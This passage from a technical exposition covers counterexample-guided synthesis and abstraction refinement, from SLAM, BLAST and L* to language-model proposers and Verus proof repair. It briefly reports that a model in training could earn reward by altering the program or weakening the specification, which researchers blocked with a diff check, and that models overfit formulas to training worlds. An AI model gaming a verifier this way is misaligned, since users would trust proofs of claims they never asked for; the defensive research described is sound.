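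The tool also relies on handwritten rules and handwritten, simplified stand-ins for the operating system. The stand-ins are needed because a driver is an incomplete program that calls Windows and is called by it. Ideally, a stand-in allows every behavior of the code it replaces. If it leaves one out, a proof no longer covers every real run. The team also had to test the rules on drivers with deliberately inserted bugs and discuss the results with the drivers' owners. Of the more than 210 rules that shipped in 2009, experts in formal verification wrote only 60. Software engineers and interns wrote or revised the rest.

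### Extracting predicates from a failed replay

The lock example needs just one new predicate, and it appears in the program text. Usually the tool has to derive new predicates from the reason the replay failed. Noll (2011), in *Static Program Analysis*, uses this program:

```
x := z
z := z + 1
y := z
if x = y then error
```

The error is impossible, because y ends up one larger than x. With no predicates, the abstraction still allows a path to it. A simple remedy is to work forward along the path and record everything that must be true after each statement. Adding all these facts as predicates removes the false path, but they soon become long and refer to old values of variables. A more economical method uses *Craig interpolants*. At any point on an impossible path, an interpolant is a formula that follows from the part of the path before that point, contradicts the part after it, and mentions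 only variables that both parts share. Here are both kinds of predicate for Noll's program, with z₀ for the original value of z:

| After the statement | Everything known | Interpolant |
|---|---|---|
| x := z | x = z | x = z |
| z := z + 1 | x = z₀ and z = z₀ + 1 | x = z − 1 |
| y := z | x = z₀ and z = z₀ + 1 and y = z | x = y − 1 |

The last interpolant is all that the tool needs to see that x = y is false.

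Interpolants can also eliminate many false paths at once. Dillig considers a loop that starts with x = y = 0 and adds 1 to both while x < 100. The specification is that y = 100 at the end. Suppose the model checker returns a false path that goes around the loop once and then leaves with y ≠ 100. One interpolant after that pass is "x = y and x ≤ 100". It stays true after every pass, so it proves the whole program correct. But "x = 1" is also an interpolant, since x is 1 after one pass and the path can leave the loop only if x ≥ 100. It rules out leaving the loop after one pass, but not after two. A tool that always found interpolants of this kind would have to refute the paths one at a time.

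Manevich, Field and colleagues, in *Abstract Counterexample-based Refinement for Powerset Domains*, show that a tool can have several refinements to choose from even when the program has no loops. Their example program sets x to 0, adds 1 three times and asserts that x < 10. A tool can remove the false alarm by tracking exact values of x, or by tracking upper bounds such as x < 8 and x < 9. The choice affects how much work the refinement takes and how many more are needed. The paper defines three ways to rank refinements, and for two of them, choosing the best refinement for each counterexample does not always lead to the best abstraction overall.

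BLAST followed SLAM as a model checker for C programs. Each interpolant belongs to a particular point in the program, so BLAST can track the predicate there and ignore it elsewhere. It also rebuilds only the parts of the model that a refinement affects. *Lazy Abstraction*, by Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, introduced this approach, in which different parts of one model have different levels of detail.

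Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2007), in *The software model checker BLAST*, show how BLAST verifies a short program that fills an array and must never end up with a null pointer. The first false path skips the loop that fills the array, which is impossible because the counter starts at 0 and the array's size is at least 1. BLAST then begins to track those two facts. After two more false paths, it also tracks which pointers are null, and the proof succeeds. By 2007 researchers had used BLAST on programs of up to 50,000 lines.

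### A program on which refinement never ends

Each refinement in SLAM guarantees that the same false path will not return. The tool's developers call this progress, but it does not guarantee that the loop will stop. When the number of states is infinite, there may always be another false path. Noll gives a small example, in which a and b are arbitrary integers:

```
x := a
y := b
while x ≠ 0:
    x := x − 1
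    y := y − 1
if a = b and y ≠ 0 then error
```

The error cannot occur, because if a = b, then x and y start equal and decrease together, so y is 0 when x is. The first false path skips the loop and goes straight to the error. Refuting it yields the predicates x = a and y = b. The next path goes around the loop once, and refuting it yields x = a − 1 and y = b − 1. After k passes, the predicates are x = a − k and y = b − k. Each is true at the relevant moment, but none rules out a path with one more pass. The proof needs the predicate x = y, because "if a = b then x = y" is true before and after every pass, but the procedure never generates that predicate.

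A tool in this situation runs until someone stops it. The user then has a model that still contains a suspicious path, but neither a proof nor a real error. SLAM's developers compare this to an ordinary false alarm from a program analyzer. Every Boolean program SLAM builds allows all the real runs, so stopping early cannot hide an error, though it may leave a correct program unproved. On large classes of drivers this happened in less than 4% of cases. The developers attribute SLAM's success on drivers partly to the rules being checked, most of which depend on the order of calls and on only a few facts about data.

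### Two uses for a counterexample

CEGIS can get stuck in a similar way when the synthesizer keeps patching its program for one input after another. In both loops, the number of rounds depends on how far the tool generalizes from each failure.

CEGIS and CEGAR differ in what changes after a counterexample. In CEGIS, the verifier tests the proposed program itself, so every counterexample is real and the synthesizer must propose a different program. In CEGAR, the system being verified stays the same during the loop. A real counterexample ends the loop, and engineers must then fix the error. A spurious one leads the tool to refine the model it searches for failures. If the abstraction counts as CEGAR's candidate, as in Seshia's diagram, a spurious counterexample refutes it by showing that it is too coarse to determine whether the system satisfies the property.

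Unlike CEGIS, CEGAR must therefore replay each counterexample to determine whether the fault lies in the system or in the model. This requires an exact description of the system. Without one, engineers might redesign a correct system to prevent a failure that could never happen, or dismiss a real error as a flaw in the model. Alignment researchers face the same choice when they suspect that a failure story is inconsistent, but they have no solver to settle it.

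## What is proved when the loop stops

A counterexample loop can stop because it has accepted a candidate or because it has found that no candidate works, and it can also run forever. In each case, the conclusion the user may draw depends on different parts of the loop. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2025) presents a CEGIS tool that fills in the missing parts of distributed protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate. The paper proves separate theorems about the protocols the tool accepts, its reports that no protocol works, and its termination. Only the termination theorem needs an assumption about the size of the candidate space.

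### Five separate guarantees

Two more guarantees concern what happens within the loop: no refuted candidate returns, and every counterexample is real. Here are all five:

| Guarantee | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted candidate meets the specification | A verifier that accepts only what it has proved correct | A good synthesizer, real counterexamples |
| No refuted candidate returns | A synthesizer that respects every stored counterexample | A verifier that finds every failure |
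| The loop ends | No repeated candidates, and either a finite candidate space or a further argument | A verifier that finds every failure |
| A report that no candidate exists is true | Real counterexamples and an exhaustive search of the candidate space | A verifier that can prove a candidate correct |
| Every counterexample is real | A check of each counterexample against the specification and the actual program or system | A verifier that finds every failure |

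Whether an accepted program is correct depends only on the verifier. Even if the synthesizer proposed programs at random, any program the verifier proved correct would still be correct. But the proof covers only what the verifier checked. Egolf and Tripakis check each protocol for a fixed number of computers, so a user who wants it to work for any number must prove that separately.

The synthesizer must handle every stored counterexample, or refuted candidates can return. In the four-bit example, the loop had to find a constant c from 0 to 15 for the program x AND (x + c). Suppose the synthesizer always proposed the smallest constant that handles only the latest counterexample. Its first proposal, c = 0, fails on the input 1. It then proposes c = 1, which fails on 2, and c = 2, which fails on 1, so it alternates between c = 1 and c = 2 forever. If it had to handle both inputs, it would move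 on to c = 3.

A loop with finitely many candidates must end if it never proposes the same candidate twice and each call to the synthesizer and the verifier ends. If there are infinitely many candidates, proving that the loop ends takes a further argument.

When the loop reports that no candidate exists, the result holds if the search was exhaustive and every counterexample was real, because a correct candidate would have survived and been found. This is true even if the verifier could not have proved a candidate correct or missed other failures. But a single false counterexample could rule out the only correct candidate.

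The search must also be exhaustive, and shortcuts can make it miss a solution. Many synthesizers save time by skipping any expression that gives the same results as an earlier one on the stored inputs. In an example from Egolf and Tripakis, the candidates are x, x + 1, x + 1 + 1 and so on, and the expression must never equal 0. Suppose x is never negative. The candidate x fails when x = 0. If a synthesizer has not stored that input, it may have no input on which x and x + 1 differ. It then skips x + 1 as a duplicate and reports that nothing works, although x + 1 does. Egolf and Tripakis's tool avoids this by comparing expressions on every input that appears in its constraints.

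Generalizing from a counterexample carries a similar risk. The resulting constraint can remove a correct candidate if it rules out too much, whereas ruling out too little adds rounds. For one of the four kinds of failure that Egolf and Tripakis handle, the constraint also removes some candidates that do not have that failure. They prove that these candidates are all wrong for other reasons, so the tool is still correct when it reports that no candidate works.

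A CEGIS tool can usually confirm that a counterexample is real by simply running the candidate on the failing input. Without its replay step, CEGAR would be reliable when it accepted a system but not when it rejected one. Ordinary testing has the opposite weakness, since the failures it finds are real but passing the tests doesn't prove that the system is correct.

In the search for loop invariants, a counterexample sometimes has to be a pair of states to avoid ruling out correct candidates. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and keeps adding 2, and the user wants to prove that x is never negative. The synthesizer proposes the condition "x is 1 or a non-negative even number". This fails because one pass takes x from 1, which the condition allows, to 3, which it forbids. If the verifier required the next candidate to forbid 1, it would rule out "x ≥ 0", which is a valid invariant. If it required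 the next candidate to allow 3, it would rule out "x is a non-negative even number", which is also valid. The verifier should instead return the pair (1, 3), meaning that any condition that allows 1 must also allow 3. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) proves that, for invariants in general, single states labeled "allowed" or "forbidden" are not enough.

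### When the checker finds nothing

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* distinguishes two queries that a synthesizer can make about a candidate. A *correctness query* returns "yes" if the candidate meets the specification, and otherwise "no" with a counterexample. A *counterexample query* returns either a counterexample or nothing, and "nothing" means only that the search did not find one. The paper models CEGIS with the weaker counterexample query because engineers also use the loop on problems where verification is undecidable. No algorithm can settle every case of such a problem, but any counterexample found is still real.

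An *incomplete checker* can answer only counterexample queries. If a loop replaces the verifier with one, accepted candidates may be wrong, but the other four guarantees in the table can all still hold. The synthesizer's candidates are still consistent with the stored counterexamples, and if the search is exhaustive, a report that no candidate exists is a proof.

The tool in *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* can return what the paper calls an "unfalsified candidate", a program that the tool has found no error in but has not proved correct. The user can then inspect the program and attempt a proof by hand.

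A synthesizer can also use the verifier sparingly by making *distinguishing-input queries*. Each query searches for a second candidate that fits all the examples so far but differs from the current one on some input. A person or program then supplies the correct output for that input, which eliminates at least one of the two candidates. When no second candidate exists, a single correctness query determines whether the remaining one is right. Researchers have used this method to work out what deliberately obscured malware does, where checking a candidate against the full specification takes a lot of computation.

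### Infinite candidate spaces

To study infinite candidate spaces, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* represents each program by the set of natural numbers it accepts. One such set is the target. In each round, the synthesizer, here called the learner, proposes a set and receives a *positive example*, a member of the target. It may also receive a counterexample, a number in the proposed set but not in the target. Every member of the target eventually appears as a positive example.

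The learner succeeds if, after finitely many rounds, it proposes the target and never changes its proposal again. It need not detect that it has succeeded. This is weaker than stopping with a proof, but some learners still cannot achieve it.

Jha and Seshia showed in 2014 that smallest counterexamples make no additional problems solvable, because a learner given any counterexample can find the smallest one itself. Suppose the verifier returns 50. The learner then proposes the one-number sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on, skipping numbers that were not in its original candidate. The first set the verifier refutes contains the smallest counterexample, and finding it takes at most 51 extra queries. This assumes that the verifier accepts one-number sets as queries even if they are not in the candidate space.

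Jha and Seshia illustrate the question with a program that must recognize the points with integer coordinates inside a rectangle with opposite corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). If the verifier always returns the failing point closest to the origin, the counterexamples (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are enough to determine the four sides. A verifier that doesn't choose the closest point might return (0, 1000), but the learner could then query points closer in.

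Unlike a preference for small counterexamples, a fixed limit on their size makes some problems unsolvable. Such limits are common in practice. For instance, a bounded model checker looks only for failures that occur within a fixed number of steps. One family of candidate sets from the 2014 paper is enough to prove that a size limit can make a problem unsolvable. It consists of the set of all natural numbers and, for each number i, the set of all natural numbers except i.

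With an unrestricted verifier, the learner first proposes "all numbers". If the verifier finds no counterexample, that is the target. If it returns i, the target is "all except i". The learner needs at most two proposals.

Now suppose that the verifier can return only counterexamples below 100. If the target is "all numbers", or "all except i" where i is at least 100, the verifier never returns anything, whatever the learner proposes. The learner has only the positive examples to go on, and an opponent who chooses their order can defeat any strategy:

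1. The opponent supplies the numbers in order, starting from 0 and going past 100. The learner must eventually settle on "all numbers", because that may be the target.
2. The opponent leaves out the next number, m, and supplies the ones after it. The learner must eventually switch to "all except m", because that may be the target.
3. The opponent supplies m and continues. The learner must eventually switch back to "all numbers".
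4. The opponent returns to step 2 with a new m.

A learner that doesn't make one of these switches fails on the corresponding target. A learner that makes them all eventually receives every number, so the target is "all numbers", but it never stops changing its proposal. So no learner can learn every target in the family.

The later paper proves the same result with a different family, the sets of all numbers greater than some i. Its proof takes only the counterexamples into account. A learner that also sees positive examples can work out i from the smallest of them and needs no counterexamples, so the proof works only for a loop without positive examples.

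The paper also considers a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than some positive example the learner has already received. Engineers in industry do something similar when they simulate a system for about as long as the longest run they know to be good. If the target is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, every counterexample is larger than every positive example, so this verifier never returns one. The restriction cannot help a learner with unlimited memory, because that learner can keep querying an unrestricted verifier until it gets a counterexample that is small enough or learns that there is none.

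A learner with limited memory cannot store all its examples, only its latest proposal and a little other information. Minimal counterexamples still add no power and a constant limit still reduces it, but the verifier whose limit depends on past examples can give the learner information about examples it no longer stores. Suppose the learner has already determined that 27 is not in the target and proposes {27}. The verifier returns 27 if some earlier positive example was larger than 27, and nothing otherwise. By repeating this with larger and larger numbers known to be outside the target, the learner can find an upper limit on those examples and then test the numbers below it one by one.

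The paper concludes that a learner with limited memory can succeed on some families with this verifier where it would fail with an unrestricted one. The proof has a gap because it assumes that the learner would get the same responses for a finite target as for an infinite one. But an unrestricted verifier would return a counterexample as soon as the learner proposed an infinite set for a finite target.

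### Conditions that force the loop to end

If the verifier can decide whether a candidate is correct, the loop stops at the first correct candidate. In an infinite candidate space, it may never reach one. Löding and colleagues give three conditions, each of which guarantees that it will, provided that a correct candidate exists and the counterexamples never rule out a correct one. The simplest condition is that the candidate space is finite.

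The loop also ends if the synthesizer always proposes the smallest candidate that fits the stored counterexamples. Size can be any measure, such as program length, that allows only finitely many candidates up to any given size. Suppose some correct program has 40 characters. That program fits every counterexample, so the synthesizer never proposes a longer one. There are finitely many programs of up to 40 characters, and the synthesizer never proposes the same one twice, so the loop must reach a correct one. Löding and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't depend on simplicity, and that any ordering with the same finiteness property would work.

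This condition rules out the endless patching that Forge warns about, but it does not make the loop fast. In the earlier example with the threshold 334,455, a synthesizer that tries the smallest constants first will finish, but only after hundreds of thousands of wrong guesses.

The argument also does not help if the problem is unrealizable, because then no correct program exists to limit the search. The termination lemma in *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* likewise assumes that a solution exists, but the paper's lemma that no program comes up in two different rounds does not need that assumption.

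The last condition depends on the information in the counterexamples, whereas a finite space or a size ordering would be enough even if the verifier returned only "yes" or "no". Suppose the target is an interval of integers, which may extend to infinity in either direction. The learner first proposes the empty interval. If this is wrong, the verifier must return a number in the target, such as 5. From then on, the learner proposes the largest interval that fits the examples, starting with all the integers. If the verifier returns −8, the next interval begins at −7, and if it returns 100, the next interval ends at 99. Each end can only move toward 5, and once it is finite it can move only finitely many times. Without the 5, the learner could go on forever, proposing all integers up to 0, then all up to −1, then all up to −2. Löding and colleagues knew of no earlier synthesizer that used this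 method.

Egolf and Tripakis's tool terminates even when no solution exists. Their grammars can generate infinitely many expressions, but the variables in their protocols have finitely many possible values. On all their benchmarks, the expressions therefore have only finitely many behaviors, and the tool can try one expression for each. They tested it on 123 unrealizable problems with a one-hour limit. It recognized 80 as unrealizable, compared with 16 for an earlier tool. It ran out of time on the other 43, although the termination theorem guarantees that it would eventually have finished.

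### How many counterexamples are necessary

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced a measure that helps to show how quickly a loop can finish. They consider a helpful teacher who chooses examples to single out one candidate from a known set. The *teaching dimension* is the number of examples the teacher needs for the candidate that is hardest to teach. In symbols, let C be the set of candidates, and let T(c) contain every list of labeled examples that fits c and no other candidate in C. Then

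TD(C) = max over c in C of ( min over τ in T(c) of |τ| )

where |τ| is the number of examples in the list τ.

Some targets in C therefore require at least TD(C) examples before the examples alone determine the answer, however well the verifier chooses them. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* uses this as a lower bound on the number of rounds. The teaching dimension is at most the number of candidates minus one, because the teacher can choose each example to eliminate at least one wrong candidate. A loop also produces at most that many counterexamples, because each one eliminates at least the candidate it refutes.

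The four-bit example has 16 candidates, so the upper limit is 15 counterexamples. The teaching dimension is 1, because the input 15 (1111 in binary) is enough to identify any constant. On that input, the AND in x AND (x + c) leaves the four-bit sum unchanged, so the result is 15 + c modulo 16, which is different for every c. The verifier that returned the largest failing input matched this lower bound with a single counterexample. The one that returned the smallest needed four, still well below 15.

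The upper limit is sometimes reached. Suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the 100 sets that each leave out one of those numbers. Teaching the full set then takes 100 examples for 101 candidates, because the teacher must show that every number belongs, and any number not yet shown might be the missing one.

Yet a loop with an exact verifier could propose "all the numbers" in the first round, and the verifier could prove it correct. The lower bound applies to identifying the answer from examples, but a correctness query can end the loop sooner, and here one proof replaces a hundred examples. If an incomplete checker found nothing wrong in the first round, all 101 candidates would still be possible.

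Ideally, the verifier would choose the counterexamples that lead to the answer in the fewest rounds. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* proves that minimizing the number of queries is NP-hard by relating it to *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a given collection that together include every item on a list. Here the items are the wrong candidates, and each input corresponds to the set of wrong candidates that fail on it. In the four-bit example, the input 15 covers all fifteen wrong constants. The inputs 1, 2, 4 and 8 cover eight each, and all four are needed to cover all fifteen.

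Every set cover problem can be turned into a synthesis problem of this kind. Each item becomes a wrong candidate, each set becomes an input, and a candidate fails on exactly the inputs whose sets contain its item. Finding the fewest counterexamples that rule out every wrong candidate is therefore NP-hard, because set cover is NP-hard.

### Learning an automaton in few rounds

For some infinite candidate spaces, a well-designed learner needs only a modest number of queries. The best-known example is L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin introduced in 1987. Its candidates are *deterministic finite automata*. An automaton of this kind reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. The target is a *regular language*, a set of strings that some such automaton recognizes.

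L* makes two kinds of query. A *membership query* tests whether a particular string belongs to the target. An *equivalence query* submits an automaton and gets back either "yes" or a string that the automaton misclassifies, so it is a form of correctness query.

The learner records the membership results in a table. Each row represents a string that the automaton might have read so far, and each column represents a possible continuation. If two strings have identical rows, the learner provisionally treats them as leading to the same state. The pseudocode in *Learning Automata* (2024), which follows Angluin's original paper, makes two checks before it builds an automaton:

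- If adding a letter to one of the strings produces a row unlike any in the table, the learner adds the longer string to the table.
- If two strings have identical rows but adding the same letter to both makes their rows differ, the learner adds a column that tells the two strings apart.

When the table passes both checks, the learner builds an automaton with one state for each distinct row and makes an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, the learner adds that string and all its prefixes to the table and repeats the checks.

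Suppose that the only letter is a, and the target contains the strings whose length is a multiple of 3. The empty string belongs and "a" does not, so the learner begins with two states. Because "aa" does not belong either, it looks the same as "a". The first automaton therefore accepts only the empty string, and the verifier might return the counterexample "aaa". The learner adds "aa" and "aaa" to the table. Now "a" and "aa" have identical rows, but with one more letter they become "aa", which does not belong, and "aaa", which does. The learner adds a column for the continuation "a":

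| String so far | Belongs to the target? | Belongs after one more a? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| a | no | no |
| aa | no | yes |
| aaa | yes | no |

There are now three distinct rows, because "aaa" matches the empty string. They give a correct three-state automaton, so the second equivalence query returns "yes".

Every counterexample makes L* add at least one state, and L* never creates more states than the smallest correct automaton has. If that automaton has n states, L* makes at most n equivalence queries, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. The number of membership queries is polynomial in the length of the longest counterexample, the size of the alphabet and n.

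The learner needs both kinds of query to be this efficient. With only equivalence queries, it could eventually find the right automaton by trying every one in order of size, but no algorithm limited to those queries can always find it in polynomial time. The learner could never be certain of its answer if it had only membership queries, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of results.

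## Loops with a language model as proposer or a checker that can miss failures

Many newer tools use a neural network, often a language model, as the synthesizer. Such a model can guess a plausible program in one step, where an enumerating synthesizer might have to try millions of shorter ones first. But unlike L*, it has no proven limit on the number of wrong candidates it proposes.

### What changes with a neural proposer

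Using a learned proposer doesn't make an accepted candidate less trustworthy, because the verifier checks every candidate the same way. Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020), in *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, built an early loop of this kind to find loop invariants. They trained a network on about 29 million small random programs, each with ten input-output examples. An SMT solver turns the specification into examples, and the network proposes programs that might fit them. The solver then checks each proposal against the full specification and turns its failures into further examples. This feedback nearly doubled the number of benchmarks the network could solve, bringing the tool level with a conventional CEGIS tool, though the two solved different problems. Every program the tool returned met the specification, but the loop wasn't guaranteed to stop.

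Mathematicians can divide the work in the same way. A language model can write a proof for the proof checker Lean, which then confirms that every step is valid. Anyone who trusts Lean and agrees with the formal statement of the theorem can accept such a proof without trusting the model.

Other guarantees do depend on the synthesizer. A SAT solver cannot return a candidate that fails a stored counterexample, because the stored cases are part of the formula it must satisfy. A language model receives the same cases as text in a prompt and may propose a program that fails one of them. Running every proposal on all the stored counterexamples before it goes to the verifier catches these failures. The model may still repeat a failed proposal, but this wastes only a call to the model.

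No such remedy exists when the model fails to find a program. Reporting that the problem is unrealizable requires an exhaustive search, which a language model does not perform. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proposing a correct program in each round, independently of the other rounds. After 1,000 rounds, there is still a 90% chance that it has found nothing, although a solution exists. A user who needs to know that no solution exists has to use a symbolic search.

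### Learning regular expressions from counterexamples

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models use counterexamples. The models had to learn regular expressions, a task with an exact verifier. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, a(b|c)* describes an "a" followed by any number of b's and c's in any order. The star, which means "repeat any number of times", can be nested, as in (ab*)*. The team varied the nesting depth and the size of the smallest automaton for the pattern, from three to nine states.

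In each round, the model proposes an expression. The verifier converts the proposal and the hidden target into automata and builds a third automaton that accepts exactly the strings on which the two disagree. If the third automaton accepts no strings, the proposal is correct. Otherwise, every string it accepts is a real counterexample.

The team compared three arrangements. In one, the model saw only random strings, each labeled as matching the target or not. In another, it received counterexamples and made one proposal per round. The full version added *reflection*, in which the model reviews its previous reasoning in light of the new counterexamples, and a *repair loop*, which tests each proposal on all the stored examples and returns the errors to the model until it fits them all or runs out of attempts. These are some of the success rates for the open model GPT-oss-120B:

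| Patterns | Random examples | Counterexamples | Counterexamples with reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Simple, depth 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, depth 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, depth 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

The extended patterns also allow operators such as "and" and "not". A stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, solved 85.7% of the simple patterns at depth 4 with the full method.

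The models sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted examples in their own prompts. Without the repair loop, success on simple patterns of depth 2 fell from 85.7% to 66.7%. With the repair loop but without reflection, it fell to 76.2%. These comparisons used one run on each of 21 patterns, so differences of a few points mean little.

The form of the counterexamples mattered even more. A proposal that wrongly rejects the string S2#run may reject S3#run and S8#run for the same reason. The verifier detects this because all ten digits lead to the same next state in the disagreement automaton, and it returns the single *clustered counterexample* S[0-9]#run. Every string in the cluster is a real error of the same kind. With ordinary counterexamples instead, success fell from 85.7% to 47.6% at depth 2 and from 76.2% to 52.4% at depth 3. The gain came from learning more from each error, as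 in CEGIS(T), which rules out every program of a given shape after one failure.

L* could learn any of these targets with at most nine equivalence queries, because none needs more than nine states. It would also need membership queries, which the language models did not have. The study is therefore better evidence about how language models respond to feedback than about the best way to learn a regular expression.

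### Stability certificates for controllers

In control engineering, the candidate can be a neural network. A controller steers a physical system, for instance by keeping a drone level. To prove that the system will return to its resting state after a disturbance, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function* V, which assigns a number to every state. V must be 0 at rest and positive everywhere else, and its value must fall after every step. The search has the usual two quantifiers, because one V has to work for every state in some region.

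Suppose a state is a pair (x, y) and each step moves the system to (y, −x/2). The first candidate is V = x² + y². It fails at (0, 1) because the next state is (1, 0) and V is 1 in both states. The second candidate is V = x² + 2y². One step changes its value to y² + x²/2, a drop of x²/2 + y². The drop is positive in every state except (0, 0), so V is a valid certificate.

For more complicated systems, a suitable formula can be very hard to guess. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a neural network to serve as V while adjusting the controller. Training made the network satisfy the conditions on a sample of states. The solver dReal then searched the whole region for states that violated them, and they added any it found to the training sample.

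dReal handles nonlinear functions of real numbers by allowing a small numerical tolerance. If it finds no violation, that result is a proof. If it does return one, the violation may exist only within the tolerance, so some counterexamples are false. The loop may then reject a valid certificate but will not accept an invalid one. The method also leaves out a small area around the resting state, where V and its rate of change both approach 0 and numerical errors become important. The proof covers the rest of the region, and it applies to the physical machine only if the equations describe the machine correctly.

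### Repairing proofs

Language models also write parts of formal proofs about programs. Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. The programmer supplies the code, a specification and proof annotations such as loop invariants, and Verus uses an SMT solver to check that the annotations prove that the code meets the specification. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model writes the annotations and revises them after each failure, while the code and specification stay fixed.

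Verus usually reports only that some condition fails, not which values make it fail. For a program that finds the largest element of an array, it sent the solver Z3 a 7,083-line query, and Z3 returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log. ExVerus has the language model write a much smaller query about the failed step, in this case for arrays with two elements. Z3 quickly returned a readable counterexample in which both elements are −1 and the recorded maximum is 0.

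The language model may translate the problem incorrectly, so the counterexample may be false. If the failure concerns a loop invariant, ExVerus copies the loop body into a separate function, inserts the values from the counterexample and uses Verus to check that the failure occurs. ExVerus uses other kinds of counterexample without checking them.

ExVerus also has the model judge whether the program could reach the state in the counterexample. If it could, the invariant is false and needs replacing. If it could not, the invariant may be true but too weak to support the proof, and the model tries to strengthen it. CEGAR answers a similar question by replaying the counterexample on the real system. In ExVerus, a wrong judgment wastes a round but cannot lead to a wrong proof, because Verus checks the final annotations.

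ExVerus solved 38% more tasks on average than the previous best tool. It cost about $0.04 per task and ran more than four times as fast. When the team disguised the programs without changing their behavior, ExVerus's success rate stayed above 73%, while the earlier tool's stayed below 50%.

*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026), by some of the same researchers, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a counterexample, an explanation and a repaired proof in one pass. The model produced a valid repair for 61.6% of 471 problems on the first attempt and for 72.2% within three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the other models tested, scored about six points lower on both measures.

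During training, the model earned a reward whenever Verus accepted its output. The model could earn that reward by changing the program or weakening the specification until the proof became easy. Verus would then correctly prove a claim the user had not asked about. The team therefore used a separate tool to compare the files and set the reward to zero if anything outside the proof annotations had changed.

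In these systems, the model writes a complete answer before any tool checks it. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) describes a tool that intervenes while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The tool uses these probabilities to decide which partial programs to extend first, while a symbolic procedure discards those that earlier counterexamples rule out. Suppose the task is to insert a number into a list, and the model has written "if the list is empty, return the empty list". The result should contain the number, so every completion of this program is wrong, and the tool discards them all at once.

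With a language model of 32 billion parameters, the tool solved 30 of 32 problems. The model alone solved none, and the best version of the tool without a language model solved 22. The tool's own checks only search for counterexamples, so it then passed each program to a theorem prover. The prover verified 17 of the 30 programs automatically. The other 13 had passed only the counterexample search until the researchers proved them correct by hand.

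### Checking only some of the cases

Often nobody supplies the missing proof, and the loop has to rely on an incomplete checker. The four-bit example shows how this can go wrong even with an exact synthesizer. There, x AND (x + c) modulo 16 had to clear the lowest 1 in x, which only c = 15 does. Suppose that the checker tries only the inputs from 0 to 7. The loop reaches c = 7 as before. This constant is correct on all eight inputs that the checker tries, so the loop accepts it. It is wrong on all eight of the others:

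| x | Correct result | Result with c = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 13 | 12 | 4 |
| 14 | 12 | 4 |
| 15 | 14 | 6 |

The constants 7 and 15 differ only in the top bit. Inputs below 8 do not test that bit, so further tests on those inputs could never distinguish the two constants.

A checker that draws inputs at random from the whole range would probably have caught the error, because half of all inputs reveal it. Three random tests would miss it only one time in eight. In general, if a candidate fails on a fraction p of the inputs, the chance that n independent random tests all pass is

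(1 − p)ⁿ

This formula also gives a likely upper limit on the failure rate p of a candidate that passes every test. A candidate has at least a 5% chance of passing n tests only if (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, which for large n means that p is at most about 3/n (the 3 is ln 20, rounded). After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. "95% confidence" means that a candidate with a higher failure rate would have failed at least one test at least 95% of the time.

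Random testing easily misses rare failures. If a program fails on just one of the 2³² possible 32-bit inputs, a million random tests miss the failure about 99.98% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 13 billion random tests, roughly three times as many as trying every input once would take. A solver might find that input in a fraction of a second, because it can work backward from the condition that triggers the failure.

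### Reusing samples

The 3/n bound applies only to samples not used to produce the candidate. A program that stores the right answers to 1,000 test inputs in a table passes all 1,000 tests, whatever it does on other inputs. In a counterexample loop, the synthesizer makes every proposal fit the stored cases, so passing them is not evidence that the candidate is correct on other inputs.

Language models do produce candidates of this kind. In *Hypothesis Frontier*, Batzoglou (2026) had models find a logical formula that labels objects correctly in several small artificial worlds. After each round, a tool tested the formula on every training object, tried to repair it symbolically, and gave the model the best formula so far and its remaining errors. In all nine comparisons, this solved more problems than repeating the original prompt, by 6 to 25 percentage points. But models often wrote long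 formulas with separate cases for individual training worlds, and a formula that fits every training world can still fail in a new one. Batzoglou therefore tested each formula on new worlds only after the search ended.

Drawing a fresh sample in every round solves only part of the problem. Suppose the loop tests 20 bad candidates, each with a failure rate that gives it a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the tester has to allow for the number of attempts, which raises the bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 6/n for 20 attempts.

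A weaker bound does cover random samples that the synthesizer has already used, if the candidate space is finite. If it contains K candidates, then with 95% confidence every candidate that fits all n samples has a failure rate below ln(20K)/n. One of the sketches in Solar-Lezama's experiments described about 2⁴⁹ expressions, for which the bound is about 37/n. For a language model that writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, n must exceed 10,000 before the bound falls below 1. The samples must also be random, so counterexamples picked by a solver do not count.

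### A missing rule that sampled tests did not reveal

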